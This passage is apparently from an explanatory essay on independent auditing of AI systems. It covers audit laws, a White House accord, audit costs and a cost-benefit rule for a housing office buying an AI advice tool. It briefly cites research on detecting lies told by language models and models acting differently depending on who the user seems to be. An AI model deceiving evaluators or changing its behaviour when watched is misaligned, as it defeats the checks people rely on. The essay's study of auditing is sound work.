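Illinois goes further by requiring yearly audits of how large developers handle catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the developers. If an ordinary fee counts against financial independence, someone other than the developer will have to pay the auditor. Otherwise, the law rules out shareholders as auditors but permits the repeat business that made credit ratings unreliable.

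Under the White House Accord, signed on 29 September, an independent auditor or evaluator should assess whether a company's safety controls work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the auditor's findings go to an independent committee of the company's board. Mascellino also reports that President Trump called the agreement morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

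In early December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The hiring deadline also falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor that starts promptly may not yet know what it is auditing against.

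Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from a rule favouring accredited firms like it, but the criticism is correct, because a company could satisfy the Accord by hiring the consultancy that designed its controls. The board committee is better placed to read the assessment than the managers whose work is under review, and it may well act on what it learns, but the housing office would learn only that there is an auditor.

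### When nobody checks whether there was an audit

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen applicants or employees unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor can't have helped build the tool and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's seller.

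In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Many may not use such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, which leaves employers a lot of room to conclude that theirs isn't covered. An outsider who finds no audit on a website can't tell whether the employer is obeying the law, ignoring it, or got a bad result and then decided the law didn't apply.

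In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors who reviewed the same companies identified at least 17 potential cases.

Gujarat had a milder form of this problem. Assigning auditors made the reports more honest but did not get more plants to file them. In a typical year, about 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no audit, both in the reformed group and under the old system, even though the official penalty was closure. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among those that didn't file.

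A housing office has an advantage over a city regulator because it can refuse to buy. It could charge every bidder the same fee, draw an evaluator for each product from a list of qualified ones, have a second evaluator rerun 100 of the 500 questions on the same model version, and exclude any bidder that declined these terms. The office would still have an interest in the result, since a manager who has already announced a launch date may be hoping for a pass. The evaluators should therefore send their reports to the council's auditors and the manager at the same time.

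## What separation costs and when it is worth paying for

The housing office now has a charity writing the questions, a university running them, benefits advisers grading the answers and a second evaluator repeating part of the work. The Ribbonfarm essay recommends splitting the tasks, but warns that this is "expensive, not always worthwhile, and requires complex systems". Whether the office should pay for all of this depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much a cheaper arrangement would achieve.

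### Money, time and people

Running a model on text questions is often the cheapest part. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers AI agents that control robots, cites a test of six models that took about 99,000 API calls and cost $4,936, or five cents a call. At that price the office's 1,500 answers would cost $75. The 125 hours of grading, at $50 an hour, would cost $6,250, and a second adviser grading everything would double that. (Amounts here are in dollars, to match the published figures.)

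Tests of agents cost more because each task takes many steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, at several hundred dollars, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that it costs thousands for some models. Repeating a task multiplies the cost. In another robot test, an attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost $27.10 on average, so the 59 failed attempts needed to conclude that a success rate is below 5% would cost about $1,600 for one task. According to *The Price of Progress*, such costs make independent and academic benchmarking unaffordable and have led to the rise of private firms that share only some of their information.

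Work inside a developer takes far more staff time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that outsiders check how well the staff of a leading AI company understand its increasingly automated research. A three-month pilot of around 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. The 150 hours exclude onboarding the auditors and giving them access to internal systems, which could easily take longer than the audits themselves. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that managers must also negotiate the terms and lawyers may have to oversee which documents the reviewers see. Some of this work takes as much time at a small company as at a large one.

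*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a basic audit of a leading developer, lasting several weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next level, which covers more of the company and relies less on what the company says, would cost about $1 million or more. The top level, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, would cost several million dollars a year. All these estimates are very uncertain, and the last is a guess, because an audit at that level isn't yet technically possible.

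Waiting for an audit can cost a developer more than the audit itself. If a product would bring in $2 million a month, a six-week audit before release postpones about $3 million of revenue, and a rival may keep some of the customers. Residents also lose out if the system would have helped them during the delay. Homewood and colleagues consider options ranging from no delay to holding back certain steps until the company complies with all of its safety rules. Even their most comprehensive approach requires compliance only in key areas. Evaluators can shorten the wait by working alongside the developer's own testers, though a tight deadline brings back the risk of hurried testing. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

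Each outsider with access could also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also report that in the Capital One breach, an insider at the bank's cloud provider noticed a weakness during a security review and later exploited it. The study's count doesn't measure the risk of an audit, because it isn't limited to auditors and omits third parties that caused no incidents. Reviewers can also improve security by finding weaknesses that the company then fixes. Locked rooms and company computers reduce the risk of leaks but make reviews more expensive.

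Some evaluators are too scarce to hire at any reasonable price. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. That seems too strict, since finding a fault often takes less skill than building the system, but even a looser standard would be hard to meet. Many people who understand the most advanced models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading an audit of their own company but let them help if they disclose their holdings, because excluding them all might leave too few experts.

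Outsiders also lack the insider's knowledge of where to look. *ReplayAudit* (2026) gives an idea of how much that knowledge helps. It tests how a customer can re-run some training steps to check that a contractor trained a model as agreed. If the contractor altered 5 steps out of 100, a customer who picks steps at random must re-run 37 to have a 90% chance of including at least one altered step. Concentrating on suspicious-looking steps reduced this to 12, but the same strategy needed 46 when the contractor had skipped five steps that did not look suspicious. The researchers calculated these numbers knowing which steps had changed, so a real customer would not know how many to re-run.

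An employee may know that the team rushed a particular safeguard, which an outsider may never learn even from a million documents. Chiodo says that auditors primarily need access to people. But Homewood and colleagues point out that even with such access, employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything.

### Costs that come from complexity

Two organisations have one working relationship to manage, four have up to six, and six have up to 15. Mistakes can happen at each handover. For example, if the charity corrects question 212 after a change in the regulations but the graders keep using the old answer, they will fail a system for giving correct advice. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that repeating a test may require a nearly identical model and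 full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics, and that this is often difficult to achieve.

Dividing the work can also leave some problems that are nobody's responsibility. Imagine that the system passes and then gives hundreds of residents bad advice. The charity wrote fair questions, the university ran the version that the developer supplied, and the advisers graded the answers, but nobody checked that residents were getting the same version. Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work. They also suggest having the lead auditor sign the findings, which improved results in financial auditing. This is probably worth doing, but it gives one party back some of the control that separation was supposed to divide.

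A second evaluator adds less than it seems to if it uses the same methods as the first. Suppose each misses 30% of serious faults. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 9%. But if their shared method can't detect 20% of faults, and each independently misses an eighth of the rest, both will miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125², or about 21%. A second evaluator with a different method would be more useful, even if it were slightly less accurate on its own. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce found small differences in how models behaved depending on who the user appeared to be. If both evaluators appear to be AI researchers, they may miss how the model treats other users, such as tenants.

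Finally, a certificate can make people careless. Suppose the office wrongly approves a bad product in 5% of its decisions, but a trial with a few residents catches 70% of these before launch, leaving 1.5%. If separation reduces wrong approvals to 2% and the office feels safe enough to skip the trial, residents end up with slightly more bad products than before. The certificate's wording also matters, because a company with weak safety rules can honestly pass a review of whether it follows them. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this kind of review from one that assesses whether the rules are adequate.

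### The developers' case for internal testing

The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessments as a supplement to internal testing, not a replacement for it. Its report argues that internal teams know their systems deeply, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that repeating a full set of tests takes substantial time and computing. It therefore recommends matching the outside work to the risk. For a model far from a dangerous level of ability, "targeted confirmation may be sufficient", such as reviewing the design of the developer's tests or repeating a few surprising results. For a model near or past that level, outsiders might also apply their own methods. The report says that assessors should get only the information they need.

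This is a sensible way to use scarce experts. The report says that repeating a test often reveals subtle but important problems, such as errors in how the developer ran it. It also acknowledges that a review of test methods can't catch errors in carrying them out, and that documents describe what a company intends rather than what it does. But under the Forum's approach, the developer normally decides first, using its own tests, whether a model is far from the dangerous level. If those tests fail to bring out what the model can do, the developer will conclude that it needs little outside checking, and the outsiders who might have noticed the mistake will do less.

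Brundage and colleagues reply that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how this has worked in other industries. They want auditors to have deep access and to choose their own measures. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because the Forum's members would bear much of the cost of audits and many of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI.

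In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) provide some evidence on how much access is enough. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of the tested model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much compute it had. More queries and compute helped more than seeing inside the model when auditors had to estimate how differently it treated two groups. Access to the model's internal activity was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different input. For detecting lies by four large language models, seeing one internal layer gave most of the benefit.

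The models in the first two tasks were tiny compared with commercial systems, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to them. Still, the results suggest that the Forum's rule of minimum access works better when the main worry is an honest mistake than when the developer might be manipulating the test. As a compromise, outsiders could run a short test of every advanced model to judge how dangerous it might be, and only then adjust the depth of the assessment as the Forum suggests.

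### A rule for deciding

Let *p*₀ be the chance of a wrong pass without separation and *p*₁ the chance with it. If *L* is the loss from a wrong pass and *C* is the full cost of separation, including staff time and delay, then separation is worth paying for when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that separation cuts the chance of a wrong pass from 5% to 2%. Separation is then worth up to 0.03 × $10 million = $300,000 if a wrong pass would cost $10 million, but only up to $30,000 if it would cost $1 million.

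On these figures, Brundage and colleagues' basic audit would at best break even for a buyer with $10 million at stake. A city with $1 million at stake couldn't justify the audit, but it could justify spending $30,000, which would pay for 600 hours of advisers' time. Twenty such cities buying the same product could together justify spending $600,000 on a shared evaluation, if their rules are similar enough for one test to suit them all.

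Whether separation is worth paying for also depends on whose losses count. Suppose that $2 million of a $10 million loss would fall on the developer and the rest on residents and the city. Separation would then be worth up to $60,000 to the developer and up to $300,000 to everyone combined. So a developer can truthfully say that an audit isn't worth the price to it, even when the audit is worth it overall.

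The probabilities are hard to know. Goyal and colleagues could measure their auditors' accuracy because they knew the right answer for every model they tested. With a real product, a wrong pass is discovered only if somebody later notices the harm and traces it to the system. Even then, a researcher would need to follow nearly 600 products evaluated under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 2% at the usual level of significance. By then, the products and the tests would have changed.

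A fall from 5% to 2% seems possible given the evidence from Gujarat, where the whole package of reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but that evidence is about pollution auditors, and AI evaluators may respond differently. If the fall were one percentage point, separation would be worth $100,000 instead of $300,000 at the higher stake. It would be worth nothing if nobody acted on the findings, and the Belfer Center study found little public evidence that developers usually act on them. A housing office can at least act on a bad report by refusing to buy.

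It is often easier to calculate how much an audit would have to reduce the chance of a wrong pass to justify its cost. A $300,000 audit breaks even on a $1 million loss only if it reduces that chance by 30 percentage points, which is impossible if the chance was 5% to begin with. On a $1 billion loss, it needs a reduction of only 0.03 points. Rough estimates of the probabilities are enough to decide both cases. On a $10 million loss, the audit needs a reduction of 3 points, and the decision depends on a guess about whether it would achieve that.

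### Cheaper partial measures

Publishing the raw outputs takes little extra work because the tester already has them. Anyone can then regrade the answers or look for suspicious patterns. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format and a public repository for evaluation results, so readers don't have to decipher a different set of files each time. But publication doesn't reveal runs the developer left out, and it exposes questions the office may want to reuse. The office could publish a sample and give the full record to the council's auditors.

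An independent tester could also re-run a small random sample of the test. To raise a true score of 80% to 85%, a dishonest developer would have to falsify 25 of the 500 answers. A random sample of ten questions would include at least one falsified answer about 40% of the time, and a sample of fifty would do so 93% of the time. Because a model's answers vary, a single mismatch wouldn't prove dishonesty, so the tester should run the disputed questions several times. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) also warns that a partial test can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks. To avoid this, the office could draw some questions at random from each type of message that residents send.

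Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, propose re-running 2% of the evaluations that organisations submit to a shared pool, rather than 2% of the questions in each. An independent evaluator would cover every organisation at least once per cycle, then concentrate on results close to a safety limit. A 2% sample can include every organisation only if they submit at least 50 evaluations each on average. With only a 2% chance of a re-run, the penalty for cheating would have to be more than 50 times the gain to deter it. Raza and colleagues accept that their safeguards reduce the conflict of interest in self-evaluation without eliminating it.

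If the office offers rewards for finding errors, it pays only for results. At $100 for each confirmed mistake in the questions or answer key, 25 mistakes would cost $2,500, plus the time of someone impartial to judge the claims. To keep the questions secret, the office could invite a few dozen advisers from other cities and have them sign confidentiality agreements. It could start with an automated check. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of having an AI model look for faults in a benchmark at about $0.60 a task, or $200 to $400 for 500 tasks. Neither method is likely to catch a developer that hides its bad runs, because both check only the test.

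The office could also separate only the step most open to distortion. For free-text answers this is probably grading, while for multiple-choice questions it is more likely choosing which run to report. New York's ban on regrading suggests that one well-chosen change can achieve a lot, but separating one step does little if the developer can distort the result just as easily at another.

The decision rule applies to each step separately. Suppose, again with invented figures, that outside grading costs $10,000 and cuts the chance of a wrong pass from 5% to 3%, and that separating everything else costs another $40,000 and cuts the chance further, to 2%. With $1 million at stake, the outside grading is worth $20,000 and the rest is worth $10,000, so the office should pay only for the grading. With $10 million at stake, the rest is worth $100,000, so the office should pay for all of it.
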